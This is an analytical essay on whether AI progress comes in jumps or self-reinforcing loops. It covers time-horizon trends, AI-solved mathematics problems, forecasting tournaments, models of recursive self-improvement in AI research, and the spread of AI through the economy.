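An improvement from 90% to 99% accuracy per step is enough to turn a model that usually fails the ten-step task into one that usually succeeds. On the hundred-step task, the success rate is still below 1% when accuracy per step is 95%, and more than half of its rise comes after accuracy passes 99%. Researchers who measure accuracy per step can therefore see progress that doesn't show up in the final scores. The jump in final scores still matters to anyone who needs the whole task done, since a program with one wrong line may not run at all.

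Scoring does not explain every jump. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can solve only if it has enough layers, however researchers score the answer. This is a true threshold in the model, but it involves no feedback, and removing a required layer would remove the ability.

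The dispute is unresolved. A 2025 survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, reports that smoother scoring removes some jumps but not others. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises the broader problem that no measure of AI ability has units of equal size, as a thermometer does. We may know that one model is better than another without knowing how much better. In that case, there may be no definite answer to whether ability itself grows steadily or in jumps, but we can still ask how quickly its effects arrive and what causes them.

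### Passing through a range of difficulty

Progress can also look sudden because many tasks are about equally hard. Suppose task difficulty in some field follows a bell curve, and a model can do every task below its level of ability. Its ability rises by one standard deviation a year.

| Year | Ability compared with the average task | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 standard deviations below | 2% |
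| 1 | 1 below | 16% |
| 2 | equal | 50% |
| 3 | 1 above | 84% |
| 4 | 2 above | 98% |

Someone who tries the model in year 1 and again in year 3 will find that it has gone from failing most tasks to solving most of them, even though its ability rose by the same amount every year. Solving one task does not help it solve another, so there is no reinforcing feedback. There is no hysteresis either, because if its ability fell, the share of tasks it solves would go back down through the same values.

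Kolt and colleagues compare the arrival of new AI abilities to phase transitions, such as water freezing. One of their examples is FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems that the mathematician Terence Tao had expected to remain too hard for AI for several years. Earlier models had solved 2% of the problems, but OpenAI's o3 solved more than 25%. If the problems' difficulty follows a bell curve, a gain in ability of about 1.4 standard deviations raises the score from 2% to 25%, and a second gain of the same size would raise it to about 76%. The jump is therefore compatible with either a phase transition or ordinary progress through the easier part of the test.

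### Time horizons on software tasks

The best-known record of AI progress comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model should complete half the time. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the recent doubling time at about 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

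Simple arithmetic may explain part of this growth. A model that makes a fatal mistake in 1% of steps will succeed half the time on tasks of about 69 steps. If its error rate halves to 0.5%, it will succeed half the time on tasks of about 138 steps. Every halving of the error rate therefore doubles the time horizon. The original paper attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, which fits this account.

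A smooth trend in time horizons could still change a workplace quickly. Suppose a company's typical software job takes a person eight hours, and about two-thirds of its jobs take between two and 32 hours. As the time horizon grows from two hours to 32, the share of jobs that AI can do at least half the time rises from 16% to 84%. That growth takes four doublings, or 28 months at the old rate but little more than 14 at the new one. The change would be even faster if the jobs were more similar in length.

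The measurements have weaknesses, but these do not account for the trend. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so a steadily improving model would seem to improve suddenly in that range. The latest models are far beyond it, though, so this cannot explain the recent speed-up. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, the doubling time could be wrong too, but this bias has not been tested.

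It is less clear how far the trend applies outside tasks with checkable answers. The research group Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. In those fields, companies can automatically check answers and train models on the results. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

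*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark results with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. For the best models on 1 September 2026, benchmarks imply an 80% success rate on 26.7-hour tasks. That length is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own internal work, which is about 12 minutes.

Naam acknowledges some objections, including that real work may contain impossible tasks and that the benchmark figure comes from a general index of ability. If the gap stayed at 133-fold, the horizon on real work would trail the benchmark by about seven doublings, or roughly two years at the current rate. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict. If that continues, the trend is a poor guide to real work, even after allowing for a delay.

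The time-horizon record therefore shows fast growth but no tipping point. AI speeding up AI research could explain the shorter doubling time, but so could companies' focus on programming.

### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics has changed more abruptly. In mid-2025, AI's best-known result in the field was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. As late as August 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) described the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems as the source of AI's greatest mathematical successes. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

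djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. Figures from the same analysis, which Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026) quotes, show that AI had a part in 88 of the 95 top-300 problems resolved in 2026.

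An older study, AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, gives a similar baseline. It estimated that half of all notable conjectures remain unsolved after about 100 years. At that rate, mathematicians would solve about two problems from a list of 100 every three years. The recent pace is about 90 times as fast.

The order of events, from school contests to Erdős problems to the Riemann hypothesis, is what we would expect if a model's ability were rising through a range of difficulty. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems. It fully solved about 6% of them and special cases of others. If the problems' difficulty followed a bell curve, a further gain in ability of one standard deviation would raise that 6% to about 29%, and a second would raise it to about 67%. But nobody knows the real distribution,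 and the remaining problems may be much harder.

The change was more sudden because AI models can be copied. There are few human mathematicians, and one may spend years on a single conjecture. OpenAI's results took about three hours of computing each on average, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000 per result. Once a model can solve a certain kind of problem, its owner can run it on thousands of those problems at once and publish all the answers on the same day.

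One theorem can help prove another, so there is also some reinforcing feedback. Four other papers in OpenAI's release cite its new result on the Riemann zeta function, and its solution to a version of Hilbert's tenth problem depends on two other new results. But a few such links among 722 papers are little evidence that the reproduction number R (here, the number of further results that each result makes possible) is close to 1. The change is permanent because a proved theorem stays proved, which does not require hysteresis.

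### Forecasting tournaments

The forecasting site Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the professionals' average lead in points per question.

| Period | Professionals' lead |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 |
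| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

The latest lead is too small to distinguish from chance. Anyone extending the first four results would have expected the bots to fall further behind. Most of the gap then disappeared between mid-2025 and spring 2026. Wilson gives no scores for that period, so the bots may have caught up gradually.

The result also depends on which bots are in the team. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

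Matching the best human forecasters is a threshold only because of how we use forecasts. In a tournament or a betting market, a forecaster who becomes slightly more accurate than the competition can go from losing to winning repeatedly. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting the founder of a start-up whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on a prediction market. A small gain in accuracy can therefore bring a large financial gain, even without feedback that makes the next bot more accurate.

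### How well did people predict these changes?

People who extrapolated trends made the best predictions about AI's forecasting ability. Alexander notes that these people had long expected AI to beat the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. The forecaster Robert de Neufville had doubted that language models were the right tool for forecasting, and wrote in 2025 that they could not compete with the best people. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville accepts that they are now close to the best people.

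Extrapolation worked less well for time horizons, because the rate of growth changed. A time horizon of one hour in March 2025 would have grown to about seven hours by November 2026 if it had doubled every seven months, and to 32 hours if it had doubled every four. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a January 2026 forecast of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40. When a new model scored about 12 hours in February, Cotra decided that forecast was much too low and guessed more than 100 hours. METR reported 27 hours in November, which is closer to the first forecast, though it had changed the tasks by then. The February score was also very uncertain, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours.

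Mathematicians were the most surprised. Two weeks before OpenAI's release, Auffinger (2026) wrote in *Open problems, open mathematics* that nobody could predict where the field would be in even three months. Tim Santens said in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that the new result on the zeta function had seemed "complete science fiction".

The bell curve may explain why such surprises happen. Suppose a forecaster underestimates a model's ability by half a standard deviation. When the model can do 2% of tasks, the forecast will be 0.6%, and hardly anyone will notice the mistake. When it can do 50%, the same mistake gives a forecast of 31%. A low success rate today is therefore weak evidence that AI will still fail at most tasks in that field a year from now.

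## Can AI's contribution to AI research sustain its own acceleration?

AI now writes most of the code inside the companies that build it, so better AI helps produce still better AI. The acceleration would be self-sustaining if AI progress kept speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or computing power. A September 2026 calculation implies that the feedback is about 60% as strong as that would require. The figure is rough, and the feedback is probably getting stronger.

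### Good's argument and the gap in it

The mathematician I. J. Good made the classic case for such an acceleration in 1965, which the philosopher Ord (2026) quotes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, so this machine could design better ones, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

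The conclusion doesn't follow, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, the second designs one that is 5% better, the third designs one that is 2.5% better, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good expected, but none is more than about 21% better than the first.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that almost any technology since the dawn of humanity has contributed to its own improvement. The steam engine at Coalbrookdale pumped water for a furnace that made engine parts, and computers help engineers design chips. AI would differ from these only if its feedback loop were much stronger, so we need to measure the loop's strength as well as show that it exists.

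### From Jones's equation to a condition for acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues build their model on an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

yearly improvement = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency. If A doubles, a company can train an equally good model with half the computing power. L is the amount of research labour, and λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and δ is a constant.

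Suppose the number of researchers stays the same and β is 0.5. When A doubles, the yearly improvement rises by only 41%, so the growth rate, which is the yearly improvement divided by A, falls to 71% of what it was. The growth rate rises only if a 1% increase in A raises the yearly improvement by more than 1%. This means the elasticity of the yearly improvement with respect to A must be above 1, which is equivalent to B being above 0 in Kremer's model of population and ideas. Economists have measured this elasticity in industries from agriculture to semiconductors and found it well below 1, so those industries have needed more and more researchers to keep growing at the same rate.

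AI could supply some of that research labour itself. This adds a second loop, in which better algorithms produce more capable models, which help to find better algorithms. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, as it was for chips and software. Suppose that a 1% rise in efficiency makes models 2% more capable, and that each 1% of capability raises the yearly improvement by 0.2%. The total effect of A on its own improvement is then

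0.5 (directly) + 2 × 0.2 (through AI) = 0.9.

Progress still slows. If each 1% increase in capability raised the yearly improvement by 0.3% instead, the strengths of all the loops would add up to 1.1, and progress would speed up even with the same researchers and computers. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, then, acceleration is self-sustaining when that total is more than 1.

This condition doesn't require AI to do all the research, but full automation makes it easier to meet. In a 2026 model by Tom Davidson and colleagues, which Ord derives from Jones's equation, AI can do research as well as people. Research labour then equals the available computing power multiplied by A, because more efficient AI means more AI researchers on the same chips. Substituting this into the equation changes the power of A from 1 − β to 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β. Ord notes that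 this counts only the number of AI researchers. If they also became more intelligent, the loop would be stronger.

### How strong is the loop now?

To compare the model with data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into three numbers whose product must exceed 1. One is the return to research, the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises for each 1% increase in research effort. Because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, Cunningham and colleagues put the return at 1.

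Another is the effect of efficiency on capability. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, and estimate an elasticity of 6.5. At that value, a 1% rise in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index, and a doubling adds about 4.5.

The remaining number is how much one extra point on the index raises research productivity. The paper has almost no direct evidence for this, so it calculates how large the number would need to be for the loop to sustain itself. One extra point must eventually lead to at least one more. If the first point makes research 1% more productive, efficiency rises by 1% and the index gains 0.065 points. For the index to gain a full point, research must become about 15% (1/6.5) more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if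 switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had raised its research productivity by 15%.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not established that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09^16 is about 4. Each extra point therefore leads to 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6, of another. With a reproduction number R of 0.6, an outside push of one point produces about 2.5 points in all before the effect dies out.

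This estimate may well be too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff exaggerated their gains, and technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Speeding up some tasks also speeds up the whole project by a smaller factor. If coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes it four times as fast, the project goes only 1.6 times as fast.

But the figure is also an average, which could hide a recent rise. For example, if productivity rose only 50% over the first 11 points, then from 1.5 to 4 times its original level over the last five, each of the last five would have added more than 20%, which is above the threshold. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between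 March and August 2026. If AI took over 26% of the work without using any staff time, the same staff could get about 35% more done.

The return to research is uncertain too. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. At 1.9, the required gain per point falls from 15% to about 8%, so a real gain of 9% would be enough. Depending on these inputs, R could be from about 0.1 to 1.1. The top of that range requires both a return of 1.9 and the fourfold gain, so a value below 1 is more likely.

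### Bottlenecks and narrow acceleration

A feedback loop that is strong today may weaken as research comes to depend on the tasks AI can't speed up. If people still have to do a tenth of the work, research can become at most ten times as fast, even if AI does the other nine-tenths instantly.

Experiments may be a tighter limit. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power for experiments and 10% for the final training of its models. Extra AI researchers would be of little use without chips to test their ideas on. Chan and colleagues conclude that software improvements alone could not produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody outside the companies knows whether they do.

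Data may be another limit. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of each year's public data and model designs to separate the effects of the two. Between 2019 and 2025, better data cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better designs by a factor of 3.7. AI can generate its own training data in fields where a computer can check the answers, such as programming, but biology may require slow real-world experiments.

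Some new algorithms help only large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping until a company gets more computing power for training. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts that this weakens the feedback loop but thinks the effect is small. Companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, so growth in computing power doesn't inflate the figures much.

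There is also direct evidence that AI agents run out of research ideas sooner than people do. When METR had agents speed up the training of a small language model, the agents found the easy improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars' worth of work. Spending on human researchers kept producing improvements for longer.

AI may therefore improve some parts of the process much more than others and cause what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose that training a model involves two equally expensive steps and AI can improve only one. Even if AI makes that step free, the total cost falls only by half. The loop might be above 1 at the start, but it falls below 1 as the other step makes up most of the remaining cost.

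An acceleration could also be narrow. The loop needs AI to be good at improving algorithms, not at running a hospital or winning a court case. Cunningham and colleagues think that a narrow acceleration, mostly in programming, mathematics and other fields where results are easy to check, is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It might not stay narrow, since AI that is good only at improving algorithms could discover one that lets models learn new kinds of work from a few examples.

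### A reproduction number for AI research

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a closely related condition by a different route. Burtsev asks what happens to a small extra improvement in AI over several rounds of development, and defines a reproduction number for it:

R = χ × a / σ

Here a is how much the improvement could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the share of that gain that a company uses, and σ is how much harder further progress has become. Suppose a better model could make research 20% more productive, but the company loses half the gain because staff can't review all of the model's work. If progress has meanwhile become 12.5% harder, R is 0.5 × 20 / 12.5 = 0.8, and the extra improvement fades. If faster reviews let the company use three-quarters of the gain, R crosses the threshold to reach 1.2, and the improvement grows from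 round to round even though the model is no more capable.

Fast progress does not show that R is above 1. A company that doubles its staff and computing power makes discoveries twice as fast but also uses up the easy ones twice as fast. In Burtsev's basic model, these effects cancel, so spending changes the speed of progress but not R. A rich company with an R of 0.5 could improve its models faster than a poor one with an R of 1.2.

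Slow progress doesn't show that R is below 1 either. An extra improvement can grow by at most a factor of R in each round of development, however much a company spends. If R is 1.2 and a round takes six months, the effect takes almost two years to double, so at first it would look like ordinary progress.

Feedback can make a large difference over time even if R stays below 1. In one of Burtsev's simulations, R never reaches 1, but AI far beyond human ability arrives in year 74 with feedback, compared with year 96 without it. In another, R rises above 1 and falls back below it before AI reaches human level. Burtsev chose the inputs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts.

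Laboratories that are each below the threshold can exceed it together. Suppose there are two, and an improvement at either leads to 0.7 further improvements there and 0.4 at the other. If they learned nothing from each other, one improvement would lead to 0.7 in the next round, 0.49 in the one after, and less than 0.03 in the tenth. Because they do learn from each other, it leads to 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 in the next round, 1.21 in the one after, and about 2.6 in the tenth. A regulator who looked only at each laboratory's effect on itself would find an R of 0.7 at both and could wrongly conclude that the industry was below the threshold.

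Improvements can spread when researchers change jobs, companies publish their methods, or laboratories use the same models and software. Nobody has measured how strong this transfer is. Greater secrecy would weaken it and could keep the industry below the threshold even if each company's own feedback loop became somewhat stronger.

### Can the growth really be explosive?

If the total strength of the loops stays above 1, Jones's equation gives infinite efficiency by a certain date, as Kremer's equation did for the world economy. Ord shows that this result depends on treating the feedback as continuous. But AI research proceeds in rounds, because a company has to design, train and deploy a model before that model can help with the next one.

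If every round takes six months, there are 20 rounds in ten years, and 20 finite improvements cannot add up to infinity, however large they are. A score that starts at 10 and is squared each round goes to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million, but it is always finite.

Growth can become infinite by a fixed date only if the time each round of the loop takes shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If rounds last 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length has no limit, so growth never becomes infinite. Rounds that last 1 year, then 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on all fit into two years, so growth becomes infinite even if every round adds the same small amount.

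The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a loop in 1985. Suppose AI systems doing research find a way to double the speed of the chips they run on. Each doubling lets them think twice as fast, so the next one takes half as long.

No real loop is likely to shrink that far. According to Chan and colleagues, a single training run can currently take three months or more, although companies can also improve a model without training a new one from scratch. Suppose the first round takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many rounds would fit into five years. But if no round can take less than a month, the rounds stop getting shorter after the 17th, a little over four years from the start. If each round then multiplies AI's ability by the same factor, that ability keeps growing at a fast but steady percentage rate until it approaches some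 other limit.

Ord's result makes a literal explosion unlikely, but change could still be dangerously fast. If AI made research ten times as fast and then there were no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress at the old rate. Ord also warns that no measurement over a limited period can prove or rule out that growth will become infinite, because the feedback loop may be stronger or weaker later. Evidence that the loop's strength is currently above 1 would still make continued acceleration more likely.

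### The jump in pretraining progress

The most striking new evidence since September comes from OpenAI, which in November published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. This loss is a model's prediction error before the later training that teaches it to reason and follow instructions, measured here on text from OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast. Under the usual relationship between loss and computing power, the decline should have slowed.

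A stronger feedback loop could explain this, but so could a backlog of human research. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed to train larger base models for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once, with plenty of spare computing power. The record fits this account well, because loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). The sevenfold figure therefore compares a period of catching up with one of near-stagnation. Averaged over the whole record, loss fell by roughly 0.05 a year, and the recent rate is only about three times that.

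The measurement may be flawed. Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, and that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of test data. Mowshowitz thinks an artefact is possible but unlikely.

Even if the jump is real, it is hard to convert into points on the capability index. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149. Much of that difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. In 2026, by contrast, the loss broke from its trend but capability indices did not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

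The index did accelerate earlier, but for reasons that may have little to do with AI doing research. Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024, around the time companies began training models to reason. Agents were then too weak to contribute much to research. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, and many people attributed this to AI coding agents. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* suggests the cause may instead be that Anthropic began training models to reason later than OpenAI did. If the loop were strengthening, each company's progress should keep accelerating, but so far each company's rate has doubled once and then held steady.

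However, the few data points also fit a mixture of causes. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) finds that Anthropic's record is consistent with a single jump when its larger Mythos models arrived, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. Use of Mythos inside the company could explain some of the later speed-up.

### Other evidence on the strength of the loop

In December, Anthropic's chief science officer responded to OpenAI by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much improvement loss misses in open-weight models, which anyone can download. Among models with the same loss, scores on the capability index still rose, at about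 half the rate of the best open-weight scores. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' private models. If it does, the feedback loop could become much stronger or weaker without any change in the loss curve.

The calibration relies on a 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate that it grows tenfold each year. If research effort still tripled, the newer estimate would raise the return to research from 1 to about 2.1 and lower the threshold from 15% to about 7%, so a real gain of 9% per point would exceed the threshold. But research effort may also have grown faster than they assumed, which would lower the return. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

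Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic came closer to measuring AI's own contribution in a 2026 study, which Cunningham and colleagues cite. They compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 beat the researchers half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview beat them 64% of the time in April 2026.

This casts doubt on the common view that AI can carry out research but lacks the judgement to choose what to investigate. Choosing experiments better could also ease the shortage of computing power, since a laboratory that learns twice as much from each experiment needs half as many chips to learn the same amount.

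But nobody can convert a 64% success rate into a productivity gain per point on the index. Suppose a new model scores four points higher than the last and doubles what a company learns from each experiment. If all the company's research became twice as productive, each point would raise productivity by about 19%, which is above the threshold. If overall productivity rose by only a fifth, because the company also had to collect data and wait for long training runs, each point would raise it by less than 5%. Only the companies have the records needed to tell which figure is closer.

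### Forecasts of automated AI research

Some forecasters now expect AI to take over AI research within a few years. In August 2025, METR asked experts and people with strong forecasting records how likely it was that growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029. The experts' median estimate was 20%, and the forecasters' was 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 AI would be able to build its own successor without human help.

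Chan and colleagues report tentative extrapolations in which AI can complete months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. They think even full automation within a few years is a possibility to take seriously. These forecasts are a reason to expect a stronger feedback loop, but they extend past trends and do not measure R.

If full automation comes that soon, the 15% threshold will matter less than the return to research. Once AI can do all the work, Davidson and colleagues' condition that λ be larger than β amounts to a return above 1. Cunningham and colleagues give a rough figure of 1, at which progress from extra AI researchers alone would continue without speeding up. Chan and colleagues calculate that with a return of 1.2 to 1.9 and no other bottlenecks, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

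## Does the spread of AI through the economy speed itself up or slow itself down?

The spread of AI through the economy creates feedback that both speeds it up and slows it down, and the evidence doesn't yet show which effect is stronger. More companies use AI every year and spending on computing power is rising fast, but most executives say AI has not changed their company's productivity or number of employees. Surveys show how many companies use AI, but much less about whether use in one company causes more use elsewhere, which a feedback loop requires.

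Friction and damping feedback can both slow the spread of AI, but only damping feedback gets stronger as AI spreads. If every company has to retrain its staff for two years before it benefits from AI, that is friction, because the training won't take longer as more companies adopt AI. A power shortage is damping feedback, because each new data centre leaves less electricity for the next. Friction delays a change, while damping feedback can also limit how far it goes.

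### How many companies use AI, and how much

Generative AI reached 40% of American adults within two years of its first mass-market product, while personal computers took three years to reach 20%. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that this means AI is spreading faster. They point out that computers were expensive, whereas a chatbot is cheap to try. Most people also used AI rarely, and its use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The corresponding estimate of the productivity gain is 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which is equivalent to 25% for each hour of use.

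*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), an online reply to the essay, objects that a survey of adults leaves out AI that companies build into their own systems, and probably misses the heaviest users. It suggests smartphones, search engines and social media as better comparisons, since they came into wide use within years.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor add that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but those people may hardly use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, less than 1% of its users chose one on any given day.

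Estimates of business use vary even more. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Business Trends and Outlook Survey found 18% of American businesses using AI in December 2025, while the consultancy McKinsey put the figure at 88% of organisations that year. Differences in samples and question wording probably explain much of the gap, so it is safer to compare figures from the same survey. The American survey's figure was 5% in February 2024, so use doubled about once a year between then and December 2025. But businesses expected it to reach only 21% by mid-2026, which would be much slower growth.

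Yotzov and colleagues tried to get better data by working with central banks. Between November 2025 and January 2026, they put the same questions to senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The American and British panels recruit executives by telephone and don't pay them, because paid online surveys attract impostors. The researchers found that 69% of firms used AI, and that the executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

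In summer 2026, nearly 9,000 executives in seven countries answered similar questions. By then 78% of firms used AI, and the executives' own use had risen to 2.1 hours a week. The earlier group had expected only 75% of firms to be using AI within three years, though the two surveys cover different countries. With so many firms already using AI, most further growth will have to come from heavier use.

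Firms have plenty of room to deepen their use of AI. A column published by RIETI, a Japanese research institute, describes adoption as "broad but shallow", with low spending per employee, mostly on items such as subscriptions and services. In the summer survey, 2% of firms accounted for more than half of all spending.

### Effects on productivity and jobs

In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, 89% of executives said AI had not affected their firm's productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90% said it had not affected employment. The survey measured productivity as sales per employee, which could hide some gains. If AI lets every firm in an industry do more work but competition forces them all to cut prices, customers benefit and sales per employee may not rise.

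The newer survey suggests a small effect. Executives estimated that AI had raised productivity growth by 0.2% a year over the past three years and would raise it by 0.6% a year over the next three. Most firms could have gained nothing so far, since the average would still be 0.2% if a tenth of firms gained 2% a year and the rest gained nothing.

*The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026) found that labour productivity was higher where more companies used AI, in data from 2021 to 2025. The method, a fixed-effects regression, removes differences that stay constant over time, such as one country always being richer than another. It can't rule out that businesses already becoming more productive could afford more AI.

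Workers report larger benefits than executives do. According to EconoTimes' *Euro Area AI Users Report Completing More Work as Reviews Limit Gains*, 56% of people who used AI at work said in a June 2026 European Central Bank survey that they completed more work. Those who didn't complete more work most often cited the extra time they spent reviewing.

The effects on jobs are also small overall but larger for some groups. Yotzov and colleagues cite a study of American payrolls estimating that generative AI cut the relative employment of 22- to 25-year-olds by 16% in the most exposed occupations. A Danish study found almost no effect on jobs or pay by 2024. In the summer survey, more than 40% of firms expected AI to change their employment, but the expected gains and losses roughly cancelled out. In May, *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) noted that American growth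 was average and unemployment was still below 5%.

Economists disagree widely about how much AI will raise productivity. Yotzov and colleagues contrast Daron Acemoglu's estimate, that AI will raise American productivity by at most 0.66% in total over ten years, with one by Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of 1.5 percentage points a year, or about 16% over the decade. The two estimates use different measures of productivity, but that explains little of the gap.

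### Investment, competition and experience

The best-funded reinforcing loop runs through computing power. Better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI better still. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their model of AI progress because it could relieve the shortages that hold back AI research. The loop can sustain itself only if each dollar spent on computing power eventually brings in at least another dollar to spend on it.

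Notes from the conference *SuperAI 2026* report figures from the analyst Benedict Evans, who put capital spending by the four largest technology companies at about $700 billion in 2026, up from about $400 billion in 2025. American firms expected to spend roughly $300 billion on AI in 2026, not all of it with those four companies. The four also have customers abroad, and data centres earn money for years, so they could still be making a profit. But the gap between the two figures suggests that much of the money for this spending comes from their older businesses and from investors who expect AI to earn more later. That kind of loop can reverse if investors lose confidence, as happened in the bubbles that Perez described.

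Competition could create another feedback loop. If one company uses AI to cut its prices, its rivals may have to adopt AI too, much as each new rioter in Granovetter's crowd brings in others. There are signs of this pressure in the software industry. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build its own with AI.

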